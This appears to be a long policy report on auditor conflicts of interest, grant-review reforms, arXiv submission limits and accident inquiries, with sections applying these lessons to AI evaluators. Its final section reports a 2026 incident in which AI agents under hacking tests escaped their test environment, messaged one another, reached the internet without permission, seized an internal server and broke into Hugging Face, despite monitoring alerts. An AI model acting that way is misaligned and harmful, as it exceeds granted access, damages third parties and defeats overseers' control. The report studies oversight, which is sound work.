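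About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). This difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, however, because those plants had long records of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the four economists' own research network, reports a 28 per cent cut in air and water pollutants. In the original paper, only the fall in water pollution was statistically significant.

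The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants cut pollution because they faced the most severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits had little effect on plants that did not expect a severe penalty. Random inspections seldom found extreme violators, which helps to explain why they achieved so little.

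Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300 per plant. These estimates depend on strong assumptions and leave out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

### Which parts of the reform worked

The experiment measured only the combined effect of the four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them and the sample was too small to test them separately. Other patterns in the data give some clues about their separate effects.

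| Part | Why it might help | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Plants cannot shop for a lenient auditor | None |
| Fixed central payment | Pay covers the work and does not depend on the result | None |
| Rechecks | Auditors who invent readings risk exposure | Auditors at old-system plants reported more accurately after a recent recheck |
| Bonus for accuracy | Honest measurement earns more | Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to old-system plants, when the bonus began |

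The bonus began at the same time for every plant in the new system, so the evidence for its effect does not come from random assignment. Comparing these plants with old-system plants rules out changes that affected both groups, but the rise could also be due to something else that changed only in the new system at the start of the second year. The evidence for rechecks is weaker still, and Duflo and colleagues call it tentative.

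They also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor could keep inventing readings. If auditors were rechecked but not randomly assigned, plants would choose who to hire the next year, so an auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency.

In 2015 Gujarat changed its audit system statewide. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed cost. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* also reports that the regulator adopted random allocation and a predetermined fee. Neither change has separate evidence behind it, and the experiment does not show how well they work without rechecks, or whether rechecks would stay honest for longer than two years.

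The collaboration has since tested a whole form of regulation, a market in permits for particle pollution. In Surat, researchers randomly chose half of 344 factories that burned solid fuel to join the market, with continuous monitors measuring their emissions. J-PAL reports that these factories emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than those under the old rules. Another trial, in neighbouring Maharashtra, is testing published star ratings of plants' emissions. Pilot results suggest that rated plants were more likely to receive a legal warning, which is a change in what the regulator does but not yet evidence of cleaner air.

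### How far the results apply to AI evaluators

Organisations that assess frontier AI have a similar conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that they generally depend on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI developers. It warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may approve whatever they see. The Gujarat findings make this warning more credible, because professional auditors there gave false results despite formal safeguards when the audited company was the customer. The same risk would apply to independent verification organisations if developers could choose between them.

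*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that insurers or a fund run by a regulator could pay auditors instead, but says there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. A regulator's fund would resemble the central pool in Gujarat. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate estimates of risk but, as with liability, only for losses up to the most they would have to pay.

AI evaluators also depend on developers for more than money. An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and could lose access to the next one if its report is critical. Paying evaluators centrally would not solve this. Plants in Gujarat's new system had to use the auditor assigned to them, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a legal duty for developers to give an assigned evaluator access to their models.

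Rechecks would be harder to copy because AI evaluators have no agreed measurement to repeat. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, with the same technology, as the auditor had, and treat a large difference as a sign of bad auditing. Two honest teams of AI evaluators can reach different conclusions about whether a model is dangerous because they tried different tasks or spent different amounts of effort. A bonus for matching a second team's result could reward both teams for running the most predictable tests. Rechecks could still catch an evaluator who misreported the score on a fixed test.

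A trial like the one in Gujarat would also have very few developers to work with. With six developers, there are 20 ways to choose which three get a new auditing system while the others keep the old one. Even if the new system had no effect, the three developers under it would all behave better than the other three one time in 20 by chance. Researchers also could not measure a rare or delayed catastrophe within months, as the Gujarat team did with pollution.

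Gujarat's auditors were private firms, 42 in the first year, that competed strongly on price. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in a more concentrated market may care more about their reputation for accuracy, but add that American experience shows this is not enough without oversight. They also recommend assigning auditors for more than a year when they must first learn a client's affairs, as auditors of frontier AI probably must.

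No published experiment seems to have varied who pays an AI evaluator. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) analysed 104 audits by 25 people but did not randomise how they were paid. Such a trial would be possible even with few developers, because researchers could randomise the evaluators instead. They could give many evaluators copies of a model with a known hidden fault, let the supposed developer choose and pay some of them, assign and pay the rest centrally, and count how many in each group reported the fault. This would test evaluators' honesty and effort, but not whether a developer would change its plans after an accurate report; in Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were those that faced a serious penalty.

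## Evidence on how research funders choose and how they have been reformed

People who study research funders have asked whether reviewers agree with one another and whether the proposals reviewers prefer lead to better work. They cannot check a reviewer's opinion of a proposal directly, because the research has not been done yet. In Gujarat, by contrast, engineers could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again.

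### How grant review works

Most funders use peer review, in which other scientists judge proposals. *A new approach to grant review assessments* describes a competition that the American Institute of Biological Sciences ran in 2020 for two-year biomedical grants of $100,000 to $150,000. The institute recruited reviewers with relevant expertise and gave them the proposals several weeks before the panel met by teleconference. Before the meeting, two reviewers scored each proposal from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), considering its importance, originality, methods, feasibility, team and facilities. In most competitions of this kind, the funder averages the final scores, ranks the proposals and funds them in order until the money runs out. In this competition, about one proposal in ten usually succeeded.

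*Reforming research funding* (Bornmann and Schweiger, 2025) cites an estimate that applicants bear about 85 per cent of the cost. The usual defence of this expense is Polanyi's argument that scientists are the best judges of science. Critics reply that panels prefer safe projects and that their choices depend heavily on luck.

### Disagreement between reviewers

In 2011 Nicholas Graves and co-authors tested how much grant decisions depended on which reviewers scored a proposal. They used scores from Australia's main medical research funder, which had funded 620 of 2,705 applications. They repeatedly drew new sets of reviewers from those who had scored each proposal and recalculated the results. Wang (2026) reports in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* that 59 per cent of the funded grants would have been rejected in some draws. Nine per cent of all applications were funded in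 every draw.

The 59 per cent counts a grant that lost in a few draws the same as one that lost in half of them, so it is not the share of winners that a second panel would reject. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tested reviewers' agreement more directly in 2014 and 2021 by giving a sample of its submissions to two committees. Both times the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). Two committees that each picked a quarter of the papers at random would have agreed on only about a quarter of their choices, so the reviewers did much better than chance.

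Discussion does not reliably make different panels agree more. In one study that Wang cites, two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores beforehand. In another, discussion made members of the same panel agree more with one another but made different panels agree less. A funder that sees its panel reach consensus may therefore be too confident in the result.

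More reviews per paper would reduce the noise but take more of experts' time. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the NeurIPS results, a paper that belonged in the top 3 to 10 per cent had a 74 per cent chance of acceptance with three reviews and a 90 per cent chance with eight. Three reviews took six hours per paper, and eight took 16.

### Scores and later success

Reviewers could disagree about individual proposals and still prefer better ones on average. Researchers have tested whether they do by comparing grants' scores with the papers the grants produced. Much of the data comes from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* cites a study of 1,492 of the institute's grants, which found no correlation between a grant's score and its publications or citations. Wang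 describes a larger study of 6,873 of its grants. Given a random pair of grants, one that had led to a highly cited paper and one that had not, the successful grant would have the better score about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

These studies covered only funded grants, which makes panels look less accurate than they are. The weakest proposals never receive money, so the studies could not test the panels' easiest and perhaps most accurate judgments. For example, suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the quality of later work across all applicants, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve and the funder supports the top 11 per cent, the correlation among funded projects is only about 0.23.

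*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* followed the 227 successful applications out of 2,063 (11 per cent) and found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. But a proposal that one reviewer loved and the others disliked would probably have been rejected, and so left out of the study.

A weak relationship is also hard to detect in a small sample. In a 2015 paper in *Science*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha found a relationship among more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, where a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations.

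Occasionally a funder supports proposals it would normally reject, and researchers can see what they produce. The American stimulus law of 2009 briefly gave the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute extra money. According to Wang, the institute funded 165 grants that had missed the usual cut-off, alongside 458 that had met it. The extra grants were shorter and smaller, but their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from the others'. The sample could be too small to detect a real difference, and it gives no information about proposals far below the cut-off. Together with the other studies, though, the result suggests that panels can screen out poor proposals but have trouble ranking the good ones.

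### Whether panels avoid risk

Kevin Boudreau and colleagues published an experiment in 2016 in which a medical university assigned reviewers to proposals at random. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. Wang cites a review of 105 studies which concluded that a bias against innovative work was the clearest documented effect of grant peer review. Wang also cites a 2025 paper which found that the NIH seems to penalise scientists who change direction when they apply to renew a grant.

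Reviewers may be right to give novel work low scores, since unusual projects may be more likely to fail. Critics object that a funder with hundreds of grants can accept many failures in exchange for a few great successes, while each reviewer judges one proposal at a time and counts uncertainty as a defect. Funders have tried several ways to address this.

### Partial lotteries

If panels cannot rank good proposals reliably, a funder can have them reject the weak ones and then choose among the rest by lottery. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013. In the simplest version, which the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy also use, reviewers set a quality threshold and every proposal above it has the same chance of being funded.

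The Swiss National Science Foundation, which adopted lotteries in 2019, uses them more narrowly. It estimates a range of plausible quality for each proposal and sets a provisional funding line. It funds proposals whose whole range is above the line and rejects those whose whole range is below it. Proposals whose range includes the line enter a public draw for the remaining money.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, object that a simple lottery among proposals above a quality threshold can fund a clearly worse proposal over a better one. Suppose the threshold is 6, proposal A's quality is between 8 and 9, and proposal B's is between 6 and 7. A is better anywhere in these ranges, but both enter the draw. If the draw has ten proposals and five grants, B wins and A loses 28 per cent of the time.

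The Swiss version avoids this problem, because two ranges that both include the funding line must overlap. But Goldberg and colleagues show that, under this version, a tiny change in one proposal's estimate can change the outcome from no lottery to a lottery among all applicants.

They also prove that a lottery cannot improve the expected result for a funder that fully trusts its own probabilities, because that result is an average over the selections the lottery might produce, and an average cannot be higher than the best of them. A lottery therefore needs another justification, such as protection against being badly wrong. If a funder has one grant and cannot tell two proposals apart, a fixed choice may have no chance of picking the better one, while a coin toss has a 50 per cent chance. Goldberg and colleagues designed a procedure, MERIT, that sets each proposal's chance of funding to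 make the worst-case result as good as possible and never funds a clearly worse proposal over a better one. In simulations based on real review data, it did about as well as existing methods on average and better in the worst case.

Lotteries may also save reviewers' time and limit the effect of their prejudices. Wang reports that applicants to the New Zealand scheme favoured random allocation by about two to one, which is evidence that they accept the procedure but not that it leads to better research. A lottery creates a randomised experiment on the grants, so comparing winners and losers of the same draw shows what the money achieved. The comparison cannot show whether a panel would have chosen better than the lottery.

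### Long grants that tolerate failure

Funders can also make failure less damaging for the scientist. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds people rather than projects. In the 1990s it appointed biomedical scientists for five years at a time (the term is now seven), was fairly lenient at the first review, and withdrew its support gradually from those it did not renew. A standard NIH grant pays for a defined project over three to five years, and an early failure can end the funding.

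Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, in *Incentives and creativity* (2011), compared scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They weighted the NIH group so that its earlier record resembled that of the Hughes group. Appointment by the institute was associated with 39 per cent more papers and 96 per cent more papers in the most cited 1 per cent. The Hughes scientists also published more papers that attracted less attention than their weakest earlier work. One would expect this increase in both successes and failures if they were taking larger risks.

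Wang calls this the clearest evidence that a funding rule can raise the rate of exceptional work. But the institute did not appoint people at random, and its selectors may have noticed promise that publication records do not show. The appointments also brought more money and prestige, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tolerating failure. All the scientists compared were already outstanding, so it is unclear how well average researchers would use the same freedom.

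### Programme managers with discretion

The US Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) funds risky energy technology. It asks outside experts to review proposals, but a programme director decides which ones to recommend and can change or end a project that is going badly. Programme directors usually come from industry or universities on short appointments.

Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney have studied how directors use this freedom. According to Wang's summary of their 2024 paper, directors tended to choose proposals that reviewers disagreed on or called creative, and these choices did not significantly reduce short-term project performance. So directors took the risks that panels are said to avoid. However, short-term performance is a poor measure for an agency that exists to produce rare breakthroughs.

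A longer study by Goldstein and other colleagues, published in *Nature Energy* in 2020, followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. These companies patented more than both rejected applicants and similar clean-energy start-ups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than the similar start-ups. The agency had chosen the winners because it thought they were stronger, and 25 companies are too few to reveal much about rare successes. Neither study compares a director's choices with those a panel would have made with the same money.

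### Golden tickets

A golden ticket lets a reviewer fund one proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given one to each reviewer in one of its programmes since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation's budget request for 2027 proposes trials. Supporters think a lone enthusiast may see promise that an average score hides, but the enthusiast may also be wrong. The published study of the Danish programme relied on interviews and surveys of grant holders, which cannot show whether reviewers used their tickets well.

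Wang tested the idea with data from the International Conference on Learning Representations, which publishes the scores of rejected as well as accepted papers, so the study avoided the problem of looking only at accepted ones. The data covered 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang ranked each year's rejected papers by several rules and, under each rule, took enough papers from the top of the list to equal 10 per cent of the number accepted that year. Wang measured success by a paper's citation percentile after two years, meaning the percentage of that year's submissions that had fewer citations.

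One rule imitated a golden ticket by favouring papers whose highest score was far above their second highest, after adjusting for the average. For example, a paper scored 8, 4 and 3 has the same average as one scored 5, 5 and 5, but the rule would favour the first because one reviewer rated it much higher than the others did.

| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95 per cent interval |
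|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.63 points | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | +5.61 points | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement in either direction | +1.91 points | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| One unusually enthusiastic reviewer | −1.12 points | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Choosing the next-best papers by average score beat the imitation golden ticket by 7.75 points. The imitation ticket did about as well as drawing lots, within a margin of five points either way, although Wang chose that margin after seeing preliminary results. With half as many extra places, the data were too imprecise to support the same conclusion. A separate check paired papers with the same average score, where only one of the two had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. Across 698 pairs, the difference in citations was only 0.17 points.

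The results are a warning to funders, who could spend the same money on the next few proposals in the ranking. The results also show that average scores have some predictive value when the sample includes weak work. They do not show that ranking beats the lotteries funders actually run, because Wang's lottery drew from all the rejected papers, including those a quality threshold would have removed.

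A real golden ticket might do better than Wang's imitation of one. Reviewers with only one ticket would save it for a proposal they felt strongly about, perhaps for reasons not reflected in their scores, and Wang could not see such decisions. Wang also could not find citation records for about 30 per cent of the rejected papers, and citations measure attention, which can favour fashionable topics. Conference papers differ from research proposals because they report finished work, and a conference's rejection doesn't stop anyone from doing the work. Most importantly, golden tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs, but Wang compared averages. A rule could match a lottery on average and still find more of the few papers that matter most.

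### Funders that study themselves

Several funders now say they will test reforms before adopting them widely. Such tests are part of metascience, the study of how science works. The NSF announced an Office of Metascience in September 2026. It plans structured experiments on proposal design, award length, review methods and funding speed to find out whether changes to them improve the quality and ambition of the results. The NSF is also encouraging scientists to ask for up to five years of support where the research justifies it. MeriTalk reports that the agency's pilot changes to review include ways to find unconventional proposals that panels seeking consensus may pass over.

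These plans contain both parts of planned adaptation, since the NSF intends to gather evidence and then expand the changes that work. It is too early to tell how the experiments affect the quality of research, because such effects take years to appear. The experiments will be most useful if the agency assigns proposals or panels to the new methods at random and tracks the applicants it rejects. Wang recommends that agencies compare golden tickets with other uses of the same budget, and decide before seeing the results how large a difference would matter. The office will judge reforms that its own agency has publicly promoted, so it has the same conflict of interest as the government economists who defended their agencies' forecasts and deadlines.

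The UK's science department and its main public research funder jointly run a Metascience Unit, set up in 2024. The unit pays for outside studies and runs experiments within the funder. It has tried distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. *Applicants as reviewers* evaluates a trial in which applicants wrote 1,387 reviews of 140 proposals, about ten for each. A conventional panel separately shortlisted 70 proposals and reviewed each one twice. The average scores were similar, at 5.8 from applicants and 5.9 from the panel, but this does not mean the two groups would have funded the same proposals.

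The applicants spent 1,763 hours in total and the panel 279, so the method took much more time overall. But each applicant spent less than six hours, compared with about eleven for each panel member. The supply of reviewers also grows with the number of proposals, which helps when applications are rising quickly. The obvious danger is that applicants will mark down their rivals. In Arbuzov and colleagues' study of more than 8,000 proposals for telescope time at the ALMA observatory, applicants' rankings followed the same broad patterns as those of earlier panels. The observatory started hiding applicants' identities when it introduced the method, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

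### arXiv's limit on submissions

Reviewers are also scarce at arXiv, the free online archive where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that AI tools had removed the practical limit on how fast people could write papers. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support requests.

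arXiv had already revised its rules several times in a year. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science in late 2025, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one in January, and announced one-year bans for submitting low-quality AI-written papers in May. Moderators could already limit prolific authors at their discretion. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors were taking up too much of the moderators' time, so good papers could wait days or weeks.

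telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, pointed out that large teams can get around the limit by taking turns to submit, because it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors. Avasthi (2026) objected more broadly that the limit ties the amount of science that can enter the record to the time volunteers have, even if AI lets careful researchers produce more good work. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. It covers every field equally, although submissions in arXiv's AI category rose more than sixfold in two years, while paulgp, an economist's newsletter, found that annual growth in economics papers had risen only from 14 to 19 per cent.

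Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions to arXiv in October, about 4 per cent more than in September. October is a day longer, so the daily rate rose by only about 1 per cent. One month is too short to judge the policy, and without the limit the increase might have been larger. arXiv also wanted a fairer use of moderators' time, which the total doesn't measure. If the worst offenders submitted less while many other people submitted one paper each, the limit could have worked even in a record month. To find out, arXiv would need to compare how long acceptable papers waited, and how much time moderators spent on papers they rejected, before and after the change.

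Conferences have adopted similar limits, and Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a strict limit of two papers per lead author. It cut reviewers' hours by 24 per cent but kept out about 6 per cent of the best papers, and it did not improve the conference's choices among the rest. The result depends on the model's assumption that authors judge their own papers more accurately than a single reviewer does. An author who uses AI to produce dozens of papers may not have read them closely enough to know which two are best.

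## Accident inquiries and the reforms that followed

arXiv changed its rules in response to a steady build-up of submissions. Regulators more often change theirs after a single accident, when legislators who had ignored the subject for years suddenly have time for it. An accident inquiry can explain one failure in far more detail than a statistical study could, which is valuable where disasters are too rare to count. It is weaker evidence about what would prevent the next one.

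### How an inquiry works

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. Its staff can enter an accident site, take wreckage and records, and compel witnesses to testify. The board doesn't regulate airlines, so it has no past approvals to defend. It lets manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, because they know the equipment best, but it writes the findings itself. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in claims for damages.

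Investigators first build a timeline from recorders, logs and interviews. They then work backwards, asking for each event whether the accident would have happened without it and which safeguard should have stopped it. A pilot's mistake may trace back to a confusing display, the display to a design decision, and the decision to an official who approved it. This chain has no natural end, so where the investigators stop largely determines who is told to change.

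Recommendations from accident inquiries are usually not binding. The US transport department must respond to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days, but it may refuse to adopt them, and some changes need a new law. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that the board's chair was pressing Congress in July 2026 to end a months-long standoff over competing safety measures.

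Hindsight distorts inquiries because investigators know which warning mattered. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of an obscure historical conflict and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. People who had been told how it ended rated that ending more likely, and mostly did not realise that knowing it had influenced them.

An accident inquiry studies one case and has no comparison group. Suppose investigators find that maintenance was overdue at a chemical plant that exploded. If maintenance was also overdue at 60 of 100 similar plants that never exploded, the finding explains little about the explosion. Few inquiries examine similar plants to check.

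### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misleading instrument readings led the operators to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Congress gave it the power to compel evidence, and it took more than 150 sworn statements and reported in about six months. It concluded that the main problems were with people and organisations rather than equipment, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of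 safety. It found that the NRC had concentrated on large, dramatic failures and neglected small ones that operators could make worse. It also found that the NRC still tended to promote nuclear power, more than four years after Congress had separated promotion from regulation.

The commission's best evidence was an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that built both reactors wanted other operators to have clearer instructions, but these never reached Three Mile Island. This largely rebuts the charge of hindsight, because someone had recognised the danger before the accident.

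Kemeny's commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five and gave their chairman more authority. The NRC tightened its requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency plans, and stationed its own inspectors at plants across the country.

The commission also told the industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of 1979 the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do this, and every operator of an American power reactor joined. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO presents the grades to the companies' chief executives at a closed meeting and does not make them public.

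Plants then became much more reliable. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and less than one by the late 1990s. The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence of improvement. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for more than 4,000 since. At a rate of one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, there should have been about eight more, but a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. Even if safety had never improved and the true rate had always been one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, there would have been a 12 per cent chance of a meltdown in the first 500 reactor-years and a 37 per cent chance of none in the next 4,000.

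Nobody can say how much of the change in shutdowns was due to INPO, because every company joined at about the same time, while the NRC was also rewriting its rules and utilities were learning that idle reactors are very expensive.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known account of the influence of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After Three Mile Island, each company believed that an accident at any plant could close them all, so each had a reason to care about the worst operator. INPO's closed meetings embarrassed executives in front of the people whose opinion they valued most. Because utilities had local monopolies in those years, they could also share information without helping a competitor. Insurers later began to consider INPO's grades when setting premiums.

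Rees also stressed that INPO had the NRC's power behind it, and events at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania support this. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives left.

In a roughly comparable case, the chemical industry set up its own programme, Responsible Care, after the Bhopal disaster of 1984, but for years the programme had no outside inspections or penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in a 2000 study that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. This isn't a clean test, because the members had chosen to join, but it suggests that a shared reputation is not enough to make companies improve without some form of enforcement.

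INPO's inspections can also fail. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant involved in the 1977 warning, found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the corrosion. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant postpone an inspection partly to spare its owner the cost of an early shutdown.

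### Two crashes, a new law and a missing door plug

In October 2018 and March 2019, two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The software relied on data from only one sensor at a time, and Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manual.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough specialists to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do so on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose these employees itself, and they reported to Boeing managers. A panel of regulators from ten jurisdictions found that FAA staff had not properly understood the software, which Boeing had made more powerful during development. After investigating for 18 months and obtaining internal documents, a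 House committee reached a similar conclusion. Its report cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, FAA analysts estimated that the plane could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The agency had this information but chose the wrong response, relying on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a correction. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

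The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 addressed these findings fairly directly. The FAA must now approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and it can fine a company that interferes with them. It must review new safety-critical features before delegating work on them. The Act also required companies to disclose more about such features and ordered an expert review of safety culture at the manufacturers with delegated powers.

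On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon, but nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to repair rivets without recording it, so nobody checked that the bolts were back in place. The board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and said that the FAA's inspections had failed to deal with repeated faults in how the factory recorded removed parts.

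The panel failure only partly tests the 2020 Act, which was mainly about the approval of designs, because the panel's design was sound but Boeing had assembled it badly. The failure does suggest that ending delegation would not have solved the problem. Since 2019 the FAA had issued the final safety certificate for each new MAX itself, including this one, but an official who signs the certificate cannot see missing bolts behind a finished cabin wall.

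The expert review, published in February 2024, is better evidence on whether the reforms had taken effect at Boeing. It found a disconnect between what senior managers and other employees said about safety, and doubted that the employees acting for the FAA were safe from retaliation. The panel had done nearly all its work before the missing bolts became news, so hindsight explains little of its criticism. After the accident, the FAA limited Boeing's production and audited the factory. The *New York Times* reported that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 checks. Without a comparable audit from an earlier year, that figure cannot show whether the factory had got worse or the inspectors had become stricter.

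### Pathogen research without an agreed accident

American rules on dangerous pathogens have changed repeatedly without an inquiry like Kemeny's. The dispute is over gain-of-function research, particularly experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters say this work helps identify threats and prepare vaccines, while critics say an escaped virus could start a pandemic.

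In the summer of 2014, federal laboratories mishandled live anthrax, shipped a sample contaminated with dangerous bird flu, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Nobody fell ill, and none of these mistakes involved a gain-of-function experiment, but they helped persuade the White House to pause funding that October for such experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. The government used the pause to commission a long assessment of the research's risks and benefits, which found very little data on how often people make mistakes in laboratories.

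In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and its parent department adopted a framework for reviewing experiments likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The framework covered only work that the department was considering funding, and the funding agency decided which proposals to refer for review. Over the next five years the department reviewed only a handful of proposals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out in 2023 that the framework gave agencies no standard for deciding when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated". As in the RAC's last years, the small number of referrals could mean that little research was dangerous or that the funding agency was reluctant to refer it.

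Inquiries have not established the origin of Covid-19, partly because China has not given outside investigators the records that might settle the question. Some American intelligence agencies favour a laboratory origin and others a natural one, mostly with low confidence. Without a finding, each side of the debate has treated the pandemic as support for what it already believed.

A policy issued in May 2024 extended review to research funded by any federal agency and made institutions screen their own projects first. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also halted funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China, and paused it elsewhere until a new policy was ready. The NIH suspended dozens of projects that summer while officials argued about what the order covered.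 The September deadline passed without a replacement, and nobody had evaluated the 2024 policy because it had hardly been in force.

Regulators could learn from smaller failures. U.S. laboratories that hold listed pathogens must report possible releases, and they file about 200 reports a year. But the requirement depends on whether the pathogen is listed rather than on how dangerous the experiment is, and the country has no equivalent of the NTSB to investigate the most serious cases and publish its findings.

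### The Hugging Face intrusion

An undisputed AI accident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with some safeguards switched off. The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. They escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, was the first to find it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack with its own test on 20 July and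 told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026), eight days after the intrusion ended.

There had been earlier signs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut the server down and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. But people had seen the signals at the time, as with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, so hindsight only partly excuses the late response.

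OpenAI investigated itself under its Safety and Security Committee, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine how the models had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and received more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' work. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

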